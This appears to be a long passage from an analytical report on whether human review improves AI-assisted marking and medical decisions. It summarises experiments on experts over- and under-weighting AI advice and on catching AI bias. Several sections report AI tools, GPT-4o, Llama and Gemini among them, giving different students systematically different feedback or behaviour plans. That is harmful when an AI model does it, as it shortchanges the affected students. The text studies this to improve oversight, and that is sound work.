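A Danish experiment seems to point the other way. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 primary care doctors, from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics, to assess six fictitious patients who might have a urinary tract infection. Each doctor used the symptoms to estimate the probability of an infection, saw a positive or negative result, and then estimated it again.

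For some doctors, the result came from a urine dipstick, a cheap test they use all the time. For others, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that analysed the patient's records. The researchers told both groups that the result would be positive for 80% of patients with an infection and negative for 60% of those without one, so a doctor who considered only accuracy would respond to both the same way.

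Doctors who saw a dipstick result changed their estimate by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Those who saw the AI's result changed theirs by 7.6 points (41%) less. Much of the difference came from doctors who barely used the AI. About 34% of those who saw the AI's result moved their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick result.

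Because the researchers fixed the test's accuracy, they could also use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each result *should* have changed a doctor's estimate. The rule multiplies the odds of an infection by a number that depends on that accuracy. Here a positive result doubles the odds (0.8 ÷ 0.4), and a negative one, which is more informative, cuts them to a third (0.2 ÷ 0.6). A doctor who starts at 50% should rise to 67% after a positive result or fall to 25% after a negative one.

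With the dipstick, doctors came close to these figures. With the AI, Huang and colleagues estimated that the average response would move a doctor from 50% up to about 65% after a positive result, or down to only about 35% after a negative one. The doctors responded as if both results were equally informative, and even those who used the AI underweighted its negative results. Huang and colleagues think this is because medical schools teach doctors how to read a dipstick, including that a negative result is good at ruling out an infection, but nobody had taught them a rule for the AI.

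This affected treatment. Doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick test. The study shows that the doctors gave useful evidence too little weight, but it can't show which prescriptions were mistakes because it didn't specify which patients had infections.

In a second part of the experiment, doctors gave too much weight to a redundant test result. They saw the AI's result and a dipstick result together, and the two always agreed. The researchers told some doctors that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick result added little or nothing. These doctors changed their estimates as much as doctors who believed the two results were independent. In comparable low-risk cases, a redundant positive dipstick nearly doubled prescribing. A teacher would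 make the same mistake if she treated an essay's low spelling score as separate confirmation of the AI's mark when the AI had already used that score.

The doctors who ignored the AI prescribed no worse, by the available measures, than those who used it. They were more likely to mention distrust of the tool or its lack of transparency, and one wrote "I don't trust AI yet". But the AI was also new to the doctors, whereas the dipstick was familiar, so the experiment can't separate distrust of AI from ordinary caution about an unfamiliar test. The doctors also had no chance to see over time whether the tool was right, which might have changed their minds.

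### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the researchers measured. Suppose a reviewer's final mark is a compromise between her own mark and the AI's:

final mark = own mark + *w* × (AI's mark − own mark)

Here *w* is the weight she gives the AI, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she copies it. If the Greek teachers would have given the better exercise an 8 on their own, their average mark of about 6.4 implies a weight of 0.53 for the AI, compared with 0.46 for a colleague.

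Whether a weight of 0.53 is too high depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the teacher. If its marks are usually better than hers, she may do best with a weight of 0.8, so at 0.53 she relies on it too little, even though she still passes on about half of every error it makes. If the AI is wrong and she has the correct answer in front of her, any weight above zero is too high. An experiment in which every output is wrong can therefore detect only over-reliance. The Danish experiment could detect either over-reliance or under-reliance, because the stated accuracy determined the right response.

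The same reasoning fits two trials of doctors using language models. The doctors in Pakistan followed some bad advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 American doctors seemed to make little use of good advice. Those with access to a model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors would produce both results if they gave an AI's advice moderate weight whether it was good or bad.

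The Greek teachers gave a harsh AI more weight than another source of the same mark, while the Danish doctors gave the AI less weight than another source of the same accuracy. The other source probably matters, because the teachers compared the AI with an unnamed colleague whose marking they knew nothing about, while the doctors compared it with a test they had trained on and used for years. An AI could easily be more persuasive than an anonymous colleague and less persuasive than a trusted test. Testing this would require giving the same professionals advice from all three.

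### When experts defer too much and when too little

People seem to rely on an AI most when they know least about the case. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care doctors wrote a plan for each patient and then saw an AI's recommendation. They left 22% of their plans unchanged for patients typical of their own clinics, but only 7.5% for patients who needed specialist care. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. The doctors whom Vinas and colleagues asked to treat an invented disease are an extreme case of people working without knowledge of their own.

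More able people tend to rely on AI less. In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024), an experiment on prescribing, participants who did better on practice questions were less likely to change their decisions to match the AI's advice. This helps them avoid the AI's errors, but it also means they benefit less from its correct advice. AI errors can still mislead experts. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, even very experienced radiologists rated far fewer mammograms correctly when an AI's suggestion was wrong.

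To catch an AI's errors without rejecting its good marks, a teacher has to rely less on its wrong outputs than on its right ones, which requires some way to tell them apart. Relying less on the AI overall therefore doesn't necessarily improve oversight.

Being able to check the output ought to help, so the Greek result is discouraging. The teachers had the student's answers, knew the subject, and could have found the fair mark in a few seconds, yet about half of the AI's error remained in their marks. Perhaps many of them never worked out the mark themselves. A school could find out by giving teachers a mixture of correct, harsh and lenient AI marks, and logging who opens the mark scheme and how each teacher changes each mark. If teachers who check get the mark right, the school needs to get more of them to check. If they check and still give the wrong mark, it would do better to hide the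 AI's mark until they have recorded their own.

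## Are reviewed decisions better than the AI's or the professional's alone?

A school can compare the marks a teacher has reviewed with the AI's own marks and with those the teacher would give alone. The teacher's review improves accuracy only if the reviewed marks are better than the AI's, and using the AI improves accuracy only if the reviewed marks are better than the teacher's, though it may save time even if they aren't.

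### When review removes more errors than it adds

With *e* again standing for the AI's error rate, *c* for the teacher's catch rate and *f* for her false override rate, review reduces the number of wrong marks only when

*f* / *c* < *e* / (1 − *e*)

Suppose a teacher catches 60% of wrong marks and changes 3% of right ones. The table shows how her review would change 1,000 marks from three AI systems. All the numbers are illustrative.

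| AI's error rate | Wrong marks before review | Errors she corrects | Right marks she spoils | Wrong marks after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 27 | 67 |
| 4.8% | 48 | 29 | 29 | 48 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 29 | 37 |

The reviewer cuts the error rate of the worst of the three systems from 10% to 6.7%, but raises that of the best from 2% to about 3.7%, although she is equally good at reviewing both. Her review would make no difference to the error rate of a system that is wrong about 4.8% of the time.

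Put more simply, review helps when the teacher's overrides correct more marks than they spoil. In the first row, 60 of her 87 overrides are corrections, but in the last row only 12 of 41 are. A school could check this fairly easily by having experienced teachers re-mark a sample of the overridden papers without seeing the AI's mark or the teacher's.

The formula counts every error equally. In the last row, the teacher makes about two and a half correct marks wrong for each wrong mark she corrects, so review would still be worthwhile if each error she corrects does more than two and a half times as much harm as each error she introduces.

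The formula also assumes that a teacher corrects an error completely or not at all, but the teachers in the Greek grading experiment left about half of the error in place on average. For marks out of 10, a school would do better to compare the average distance from the right mark before and after review. The formula also treats *c* and *f* as fixed, although a teacher's habits may change when errors become rare.

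### What 106 earlier experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

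The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, and results were better where they created something, such as a piece of text. The combination also tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because someone who is good at a task can also tell when to ignore advice about it.

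Both exceptions matter for marking. A teacher and an AI might work well together on writing a comment on an essay but badly on choosing a mark out of 10, because writing a comment is closer to creating something, while choosing a mark is a decision.

Comparing reviewed decisions with those of the teachers or the AI alone, whichever were better, is a demanding test. A school can match the better of the two without review only if it knows in advance which is more accurate, and many schools don't. Picking the higher of two measured averages also tends to overstate the winner's accuracy slightly, because some of its lead will be luck.

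The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023. Most of the AI systems in them were much weaker than today's, so their average result is a poor guide to what a teacher and a current model would achieve together. The second exception may be more likely to still hold, but it isn't reassuring for review, because AI now outperforms people at more tasks than it did then.

### Radiologists with and without an AI

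One large experiment shows how a professional can receive good advice without making better judgments. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients of Stanford University's hospitals. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of several abnormalities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

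Sometimes the researchers showed the radiologists only the X-ray. At other times they added the AI's estimated probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray.

Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess every case and used their average opinion as the standard. "Accurate" here means close to that average, which could be wrong about some patients.

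By this measure, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average their estimates came no closer to the panel's. The radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the predictions. Having the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the panel's. This modest benefit supports the argument that practitioners know useful things an AI doesn't.

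The average changed little because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who had been uncertain, but worsened the judgments of those who had been correctly confident that nothing was there. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI.

### Two mistakes in combining evidence

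Agarwal and colleagues explain the result by two mistakes. The first is that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The researchers described each radiologist's final judgement with an equation:

final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b* × (radiologist's own odds)^*d*

Someone who gave both sources full weight would have *b* = 1 and *d* = 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 50%, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply the odds by four. If the two sources are independent, she should raise her estimate to 80%. With a *b* of 0.26, she raises it only to about 59%.

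Adjusting too little to good advice wastes some of it but can't by itself make a decision worse. A radiologist who moves her estimate in the right direction but stops too soon is still closer to the truth than if she hadn't moved it, so something else must explain why the AI's uncertain predictions did harm.

The second mistake is to treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it is based on the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, while the AI estimates 30%. The AI's figure is well above 10%, so a radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence raises her own. But the AI is probably responding to the shadow that she has already taken into account. Once she allows for that, the 30% may be a reason to lower her estimate.

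The radiologists behaved much like this. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, though combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. In 22.5% of the assessments, ignoring the overlap would move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, and the AI's predictions moved the estimates 0.042 further from the panel's on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, ignoring the overlap would move the estimate in the right direction without overshooting, and the predictions brought the estimates 0.095 closer. In the remaining assessments, roughly half, the theory gives no clear prediction, and the estimates ended up 0.032 further away. Weighted by their frequency, these changes almost exactly cancel.

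The Danish doctors in the previous section made the same two mistakes with an AI and a dipstick, so it is less likely that either result is peculiar to one experiment.

### Dividing the cases instead of reviewing them

Radiologists would have done better than the AI alone if they had combined its predictions perfectly with their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues measured how often a reader assigns a higher probability of an abnormality to a patient who has one than to a patient who doesn't. The AI did so 85% of the time, and an ideal combination of AI and radiologist would have done so 88% of the time. So the radiologists had something to add, but most of them couldn't add it while looking at the AI's prediction.

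The researchers then calculated the best way to divide cases among the AI alone, radiologists who don't see the AI's prediction, and radiologists who do. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing, and they assigned each case based on the AI's prediction.

For one common abnormality, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to about 51%. They decide most of those cases better without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined evidence correctly, they should decide many more cases with the AI's help.

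Requiring a radiologist to check every AI reading would therefore mean using an arrangement that was seldom the best one in this experiment. But the experiment doesn't support leaving every case to the AI either, because radiologists were more accurate than the AI on cases where it was unsure.

These findings may not apply directly to a school or even to a modern hospital. The AI dates from 2019 and read only images. The radiologists saw 50 practice examples but had no chance to learn from their mistakes over months of use. The calculation also assumes that they would read a case the same way if they knew the AI had passed it on, though knowing this might make them suspect that the case was difficult. Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether the findings hold for generative AI. A language model can point to the sentence that lost a student a mark, which gives a reviewer something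 to check that a bare probability does not.

### Feedback on economics essays

The most encouraging trial in education involved comments more than marks. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, studied 354 students and 11 teaching assistants on an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan in early 2025. For each of two essays, the students submitted a first draft, received comments from a teaching assistant, and submitted a revised draft. The assistants graded 1,366 drafts.

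The researchers randomly assigned some assistants to use a program called FeedbackWriter for the first essay. The others used a version with the same layout, rubric and collection of comments from earlier years, but no AI. The two groups swapped for the second essay.

FeedbackWriter uses the language model GPT-4o to work through the rubric one item at a time. For each item, it:

- highlights the sentences in the essay that bear on it
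- judges whether the student has met it
- drafts a comment, which is usually a question that hints at the problem without giving the answer

The assistant can move the highlight, reverse the judgement, edit the comment or ask for a new one. The boxes for the final comments and the score stay blank until the assistant fills them, so nothing goes to the student by default. There is no "approve all" button, so each comment requires a separate action, though the assistant can still act without reading carefully. In interviews, the assistants said they made their own judgement before looking at the AI's.

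Lu and colleagues estimate that students who received feedback written with the AI's help scored 5 percentage points higher on their final drafts, after adjusting for the first draft, the assignment and differences between students and assistants. They give the effect size as 0.50 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. But final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so 5 points is only about 0.3 standard deviations. The higher figure presumably compares the gain with the smaller variation that remains after the adjustments.

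Part of the explanation is probably that students got more feedback. On the first drafts of the second essay, assistants with the AI wrote an average of 15.1 comments, compared with 7.5 for those without it. The AI didn't save assistants any time, which is the benefit schools usually hope for, but it seems to have let them do more in the same hours.

The students did no better on a test the day after they handed in their final drafts. The analysis held the quality of the final draft constant, which could have hidden learning that came from revising well, but the raw scores give no evidence of this. They averaged 59% with the AI and 56% without it, but more of the scores with the AI came from the first essay's test, on which everyone did much better, and that alone would produce a gap of about 3 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gives a student too little practice on each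 idea to affect a test.

The scoring is also a problem, because GPT-4o judged the revisions using the same procedure that had generated the suggestions. If it misread a rubric item, FeedbackWriter might have prompted students to revise their essays to fit the misreading, and they would then have received higher scores for doing so. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o because the assistants' own scores varied too much. They also had an expert mark 60 essays by hand, who agreed with GPT-4o on 84.6% of judgements. That is good agreement, but blind human scores for every essay would have been more convincing.

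### Whether the assistants improved on the AI

The trial shows that teaching assistants gave more useful feedback with an AI than without one. It didn't test whether they improved on the AI's comments, because no students received those comments unreviewed.

The logs show that the assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements about whether a student had met a rubric item and reversed the other 11.3%, or 2,747 judgements. Each judgement was a yes or no, so the review improved accuracy if more than half of the reversals were right. The assistants knew the course well and had trained for a semester, so more than half probably were, but nobody checked. If the expert's 84.6% held for all the essays, the AI was wrong about 15% of the time. The assistants reversed only 11.3% of its judgements, so they must have left some errors in place even if every reversal was correct.

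*AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* (Heinrich, Baily and colleagues, 2025) made a comparison that the FeedbackWriter trial lacked. In four university classes in 2023–24, instructors graded about ten randomly chosen answers to each short question. GPT-4 graded the rest, using those answers as examples. Students then received its marks and comments and could ask for a person to re-mark any answer. The data covered 271 students and 3,080 answers, of which GPT-4 graded 88%.

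The differences were mostly small. Students asked for a re-mark about 0.9 percentage points more often when a person had graded the answer, and were about 2 points more likely to call their feedback helpful when a person had graded some of their work. The only re-mark request that made a real difference came after a person had copied the AI's output into the wrong place or pasted the wrong text.

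This doesn't establish that the AI's marks were as accurate as the instructors'. Students complained about only 1.4% of answers, and they had no reason to report a mark that was too high. But if the AI and the instructors were about equally accurate, as Heinrich and colleagues believe, a school might gain little from having an instructor review every answer. She would spend most of her time confirming marks she would have given anyway, and some of her overrides would only replace one reasonable mark with another.

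To find out whether review adds anything, a researcher would have to randomly assign the same essays to an AI, a teacher, and a teacher reviewing the AI's work. Neither trial did this, and their results can't simply be combined, because short answers in political science and long essays in economics differ too much.

### Teachers who prepare lessons with AI

A larger trial in schools gave a less favourable result. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly assigned teachers at a chain of private schools in Turkey to receive an AI teaching tool or carry on as usual. The trial lasted ten weeks in spring 2025 and covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 middle and high school students, according to Barshay (2026) in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. The tool was a version of ChatGPT that the researchers adapted to the national curriculum,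 and teachers used it mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

Students whose teachers had the tool rated their courses as less enjoyable, interesting and important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, a small effect, and fell further where the teacher had already been a heavy user of AI. Average achievement didn't change, but both achievement and confidence fell among students of lower-performing teachers. The schools used external standardised exams, so how strictly the teachers marked can't explain the fall in achievement.

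These teachers were in the loop in that they chose what to use in class, though they weren't reviewing decisions about students. Their involvement was not enough to make the AI's material an improvement on what they would otherwise have done.

The reason for this is less clear. Sungu told Barshay that stronger teachers may treat the AI's output as a first draft and revise it, while weaker ones use it unchanged. That would fit the idea that review works only when the reviewer puts real effort into it. But the researchers didn't observe lessons or examine the materials, so they don't know who revised what. They also identified lower-performing teachers by their students' earlier marks, which may partly reflect the students rather than the teaching.

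Teachers in the other group could use any AI tools they liked, so the trial measured the effect of adding this particular tool. The effect of using AI compared with no AI could be larger or smaller.

Teachers' impressions were a poor guide to whether the tool helped students learn. On average, teachers in the trial didn't change their minds about whether AI helps or harms learning, but those who had used it a lot beforehand became more pessimistic and those who had used it little became more optimistic. A head teacher who asked staff whether the tool was working would have received mixed answers that depended more on their past use of AI than on their students' learning.

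The two trials differed in too many ways to attribute the difference in their results to FeedbackWriter's design alone. FeedbackWriter tied every suggestion to a rubric and a sentence in the student's essay, while the Turkish tool left teachers much freer, but the trials also differed in country, age group, task and outcome. The assistants in Michigan had also been hired through a competitive process, and either result might have been different with the other trial's staff.

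### When the overseer is weaker than the AI

Human review is hardest to justify on accuracy when the AI is much better at the task than the reviewer. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose which tests to order. The system and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases, asking questions and requesting tests until they settled on a diagnosis.

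Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right on 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, says that there were 304 difficult cases and that doctors without reference materials scored 22%.

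The reported results compare the system with doctors working alone. They don't include doctors who reviewed its diagnoses, but a rough calculation shows how difficult that job would be. It assumes that a doctor with reference materials is right on 36% of the difficult cases, whether or not the AI is right. If she overruled the AI whenever she disagreed with it, then in 100 cases she would correct about 6 of its 17 errors but replace about 53 of its 83 correct diagnoses with wrong ones.

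Disagreement alone would therefore be a bad reason for her to override the AI. Suppose she is more selective and still catches those 6 errors, a catch rate of 36%. By the formula above, her review would help only if she overturned fewer than 7.4% of the AI's correct diagnoses, although her own diagnosis would have been different in most of the cases the AI got right. She would have to defer nearly always, and override only when she had a specific reason to think the AI was wrong.

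Recognising an error can take less skill than finding the answer. A student who can't solve an equation can still substitute a proposed solution and see that it fails. Similarly, a generalist might notice that the AI's diagnosis doesn't fit a blood result, even if she has no better diagnosis to offer. She could then order another test or ask a specialist.

The professional may also know something the AI doesn't. In a simulated case, everything relevant is in a file, and either side can get it by asking. But a doctor on a ward can see that a patient is more breathless than yesterday, or hear from a relative that he has stopped taking his tablets. The radiology experiment suggests that such knowledge is useful, but that a doctor may struggle to combine it with the AI's advice.

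The gap is probably smaller in practice than these figures imply. According to 박, the technology site TechCrunch pointed out that specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult, not generalists working alone. Specialists and teams would make better overseers, but the study gives no figure for them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that a simulation doesn't establish what happens to patients. Microsoft is starting a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. If that study compares the AI's diagnoses before and after a doctor reviews them, its measured result could replace this calculation.

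A similar gap in marking would be harder to recognise. A patient either has a disease or doesn't, even when doctors can't tell, but the right mark for an essay is largely whatever experienced teachers would agree on. An AI therefore can't be much better than those teachers as a group, but it can easily be closer to their agreed mark than one tired teacher is, just as the radiologists' AI was closer to the panel than most individual radiologists were. A school could check by having several teachers agree on marks for a sample of essays, then measuring how much the AI's marks and each reviewer's marks differ from the agreed ones.

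## Can a reviewer see bias in individual cases?

A grading system is biased when it gives one group of students lower marks than others for equally good work. An AI's marks can be close to the agreed ones on average and still be unfair, if most of its errors fall on the same group. A teacher can find a plain mistake, such as a correct answer the AI missed, by looking at one paper, but she may not be able to find bias that way. If reasonable teachers could give an essay either a 6 or a 7, and the AI gives the 6 a little more often to students from one group, she could defend every one of those 6s.

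### Why a class is too small

Suppose an AI marks students who speak another language at home 0.3 points too low on average. If it gives only whole marks, this could mean that three in ten of them lose one mark and the rest lose none. Suppose also that their work is as good as everyone else's, and that marks otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1.

A teacher has 30 students, 10 of them from this group, and compares the two groups' average marks. The standard error, which is the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce, is

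√(1/10 + 1/20) ≈ 0.39

The bias is too small for the reviewer to tell from chance in a single class. In about one class in five, the group it disadvantages would still have the higher average. The gap would reach statistical significance in only about one class in eight.

Among 10,000 students, a third of them in the group, the standard error is about 0.02. The bias is about 14 times that, too large to attribute to chance. With about 390 students, the chance of detecting the bias would be 80%. A teacher with five classes of 30 would have about a 40% chance. Adding assignments would help less than adding students, because a strong student tends to do well on every assignment.

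The example assumes that the two groups' work is equally good. In a real district, a gap of 0.3 might instead reflect worse teaching in earlier years. A large sample would show the gap but not its cause.

A teacher can also reduce a bias without noticing it. If she gives the AI's mark about half the weight, as the Greek teachers may have done, about half of the 0.3-point bias remains. But if she changes only the marks that look wrong, nearly all of the bias remains, because a mark that is one point too low rarely looks wrong.

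### AI feedback that changes with the student

A reviewer has even less basis for spotting bias in written comments, because there is no single right comment. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half the essays were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like landform on Mars is natural.

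Each model first commented on every essay with no information about the writer. The researchers then repeated the request 12 times, each time with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class." The essays stayed the same, so any consistent change in the feedback came from the added sentence.

For eight of the descriptions, the researchers listed the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback from a comparison, such as feedback for a student described as white. They then measured the share of words in the feedback that came from each list, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic.

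| Description | Some words on its list | Share with no description | Share with the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | correct, verb, mistake | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | try, easier, shorter | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Low achievement | should, error, unclear | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Black | experience, powerful, responsibility | 1.0% | 2.9% |
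| Hispanic | cultural, family, English | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | respect, culture, academic | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, feel | 6.1% | 6.7% |

The share of words from the "Black" list almost tripled, but the increase was only about two words in every hundred. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen each list from words that appeared more often in the same feedback. Their examples are more telling. A student described as an English learner might read "Remember to capitalize 'I' when you use it to refer to yourself." When the student was not described, the models more often wrote comments such as "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim." Tan and colleagues conclude that students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism.

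The advice about capital letters is correct, and a teacher reviewing it would have no reason to object. To notice the problem, she would have to realize that a comment about evidence was missing. Tan told The Hechinger Report that teachers should review AI feedback before passing it on. A careful teacher might well add the missing comment, but she would fix one student's feedback without learning that other students like him have the same problem.

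Some of these changes may be good teaching, because a student who is learning English may need more help with grammar. Tan and colleagues accept that adapting to a student isn't wrong in itself, and want developers to make the approach explicit. Their study measured the wording of the feedback, not whether anyone learned less from it. Teachers are also unlikely to type a student's race into a prompt. When the researchers supplied only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

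However, the AI may get such details without the teacher's help if the school connects it to its student records system. Sparks (2026) also notes in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* that the study left out the newest models. Tan and colleagues doubt that more capable models alone will solve the problem, but someone would have to repeat the test with newer models to find out.

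### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, ran a similar test on products sold to schools. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), its researchers asked Google Gemini and MagicSchool for plans to help a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same prompt 50 times with names they considered typically white and 50 with names they considered typically Black, half male and half female. All the prompts described the same imaginary student under different names, although CSBA's *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants* describes the results as plans for 50 white and 50 Black students.

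In its plan for Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression. For Lakeesha it recommended "immediate" responses, and Kareem's plan didn't include any guidance on responding to aggression. Across the whole sample, the plans for students with Black-coded names were less supportive. *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) reports that Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, read some of those plans individually and thought they were "pretty good". Torney noticed the differences only after comparing all the plans for one set of names with all the plans for the other.

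This is direct evidence that even someone looking for bias can miss it in a single output, but weaker evidence about how biased the products were. A chatbot gives different answers to the same prompt, so three plans out of a hundred would differ somewhat regardless of the names, and the examples don't show how large the average difference was. Google and MagicSchool both said they couldn't reproduce the result, but Google turned off its shortcut for generating behaviour strategies while it did more testing.

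Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* tells teachers to check AI-generated content for bias. Checking will catch a crude stereotype in a lesson plan, but Torney's own experience suggests it won't catch a difference like the one between Annie's plan and Lakeesha's. The same page also advises schools not to use AI for behaviour plans, which protects students even if no one notices the pattern.

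### When the reviewer is biased too

A reviewer can add a bias of her own. To test this, Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 members of the public online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and predicted how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Some participants also saw a computer's risk score, which took account of age, type of offence and criminal record but not race.

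When the score was higher than people's unaided predictions, seeing it moved predictions 68% of the way towards the score for Black defendants but only 54% for white ones. When the score was lower, it moved predictions about 60% of the way for both. Participants also set the risk above the score more often for Black defendants (30% of the time) than for white ones (22%).

The first effect was small in absolute terms. When the score pointed upwards, it raised the average prediction by 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 for white ones. Nobody could see this difference of about one point in a single prediction, especially as participants answered in steps of ten.

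The second effect didn't seem to come from race directly. Participants raised their risk estimates for defendants with more arrests and convictions, which the score had already counted, and Black defendants had more of both on average. A teacher who double-counts weak spelling could likewise disadvantage students who are still learning English, even if the teacher isn't prejudiced.

Participants' opinions of the score's fairness were also unrelated to how unequal its false alarms were for the Black and white defendants they saw. This is not surprising, because each participant saw fewer defendants than there are students in a class.

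The participants were not judges, and Green and Chen say that further research is needed to establish whether judges behave the same way. *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) summarises their later experiments, which added loan applications, tried six ways of presenting the score, and found the same kind of disparity. Other evidence is mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined real decisions by child-welfare staff and found no sign that they followed a risk tool's recommendations differently for Black and white children. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) cites another online experiment in which a defendant's race didn't affect people's predictions.

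The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, describes an experiment in which human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's advice. They were just as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Human oversight therefore did little to protect applicants, whereas changing the AI reduced gender bias.

In a University of Washington experiment on hiring, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five were equally well qualified. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants' choices followed the AI's biased suggestions. Any three of those four candidates made a reasonable shortlist, so a participant who looked only for mistakes would have found none.

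### Teachers' biases in marking

Tan and colleagues think that the models learned their habits from human writing, and the habits resemble those of teachers. Earlier studies they cite found that teachers, especially white teachers, overpraise minority students' work and hold back criticism for fear of appearing racist. Other studies found that teachers expect less of students with learning disabilities and of English learners. A teacher who would have softened her own comments in this way is likely to find the AI's softened comments normal.

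Teachers' biases don't all point in the same direction, though:

- In an American experiment, teachers were less likely to rate a piece of writing as being at grade level when it seemed to come from a Black child than when it seemed to come from a white one. Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* reports that the gap had no connection with teachers' measured racial attitudes.
- In Germany, Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026), in *Discrimination in Grading?*, compared anonymously marked tests with teachers' own ratings. Ethnic minority students did better, relative to their classmates, when their teachers rated them.
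- Murphy and Wyness compared students just above and just below grade boundaries that teachers had set, and found a bias in favour of girls and students from richer families.

A reviewer's bias could therefore cancel the AI's or add to it. If the AI marks a group 0.3 too low and the teacher tends to be generous to that group, her review may make the final marks fairer, though neither she nor the school would know why. With another teacher or another group, the review could make the marks less fair.

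Goulas and Megalokonomou, who ran the Greek grading experiment, have registered a plan to test this with Tajali in *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026). In the trial, 3,000 teachers would each mark one student's handwritten answers, with the student's name varied at random. A third would work without AI, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and a third would have an assistant trained to give either fair or harsh guidance. The trial would show whether the gap in marks between names is larger or smaller when teachers have an AI.

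The trial was registered to end on 10 July 2026, but the team has published no results. In August, EducationHQ still listed the question among projects the researchers were exploring. Even with 3,000 teachers, the trial may be too small to answer it. If the names form two equal groups, the trial could reliably detect an AI's effect on the gap only if the AI changed the gap by at least about a quarter of a standard deviation.

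### Three ways to find bias

Reading outputs one at a time is a poor way to find bias, so a school needs a way to compare them. There are three methods, and each can miss some bias.

| Method | What it compares | What it can miss | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate audit | Marks for different groups across many students | The cause of a gap, and bias against very small groups | A district or vendor |
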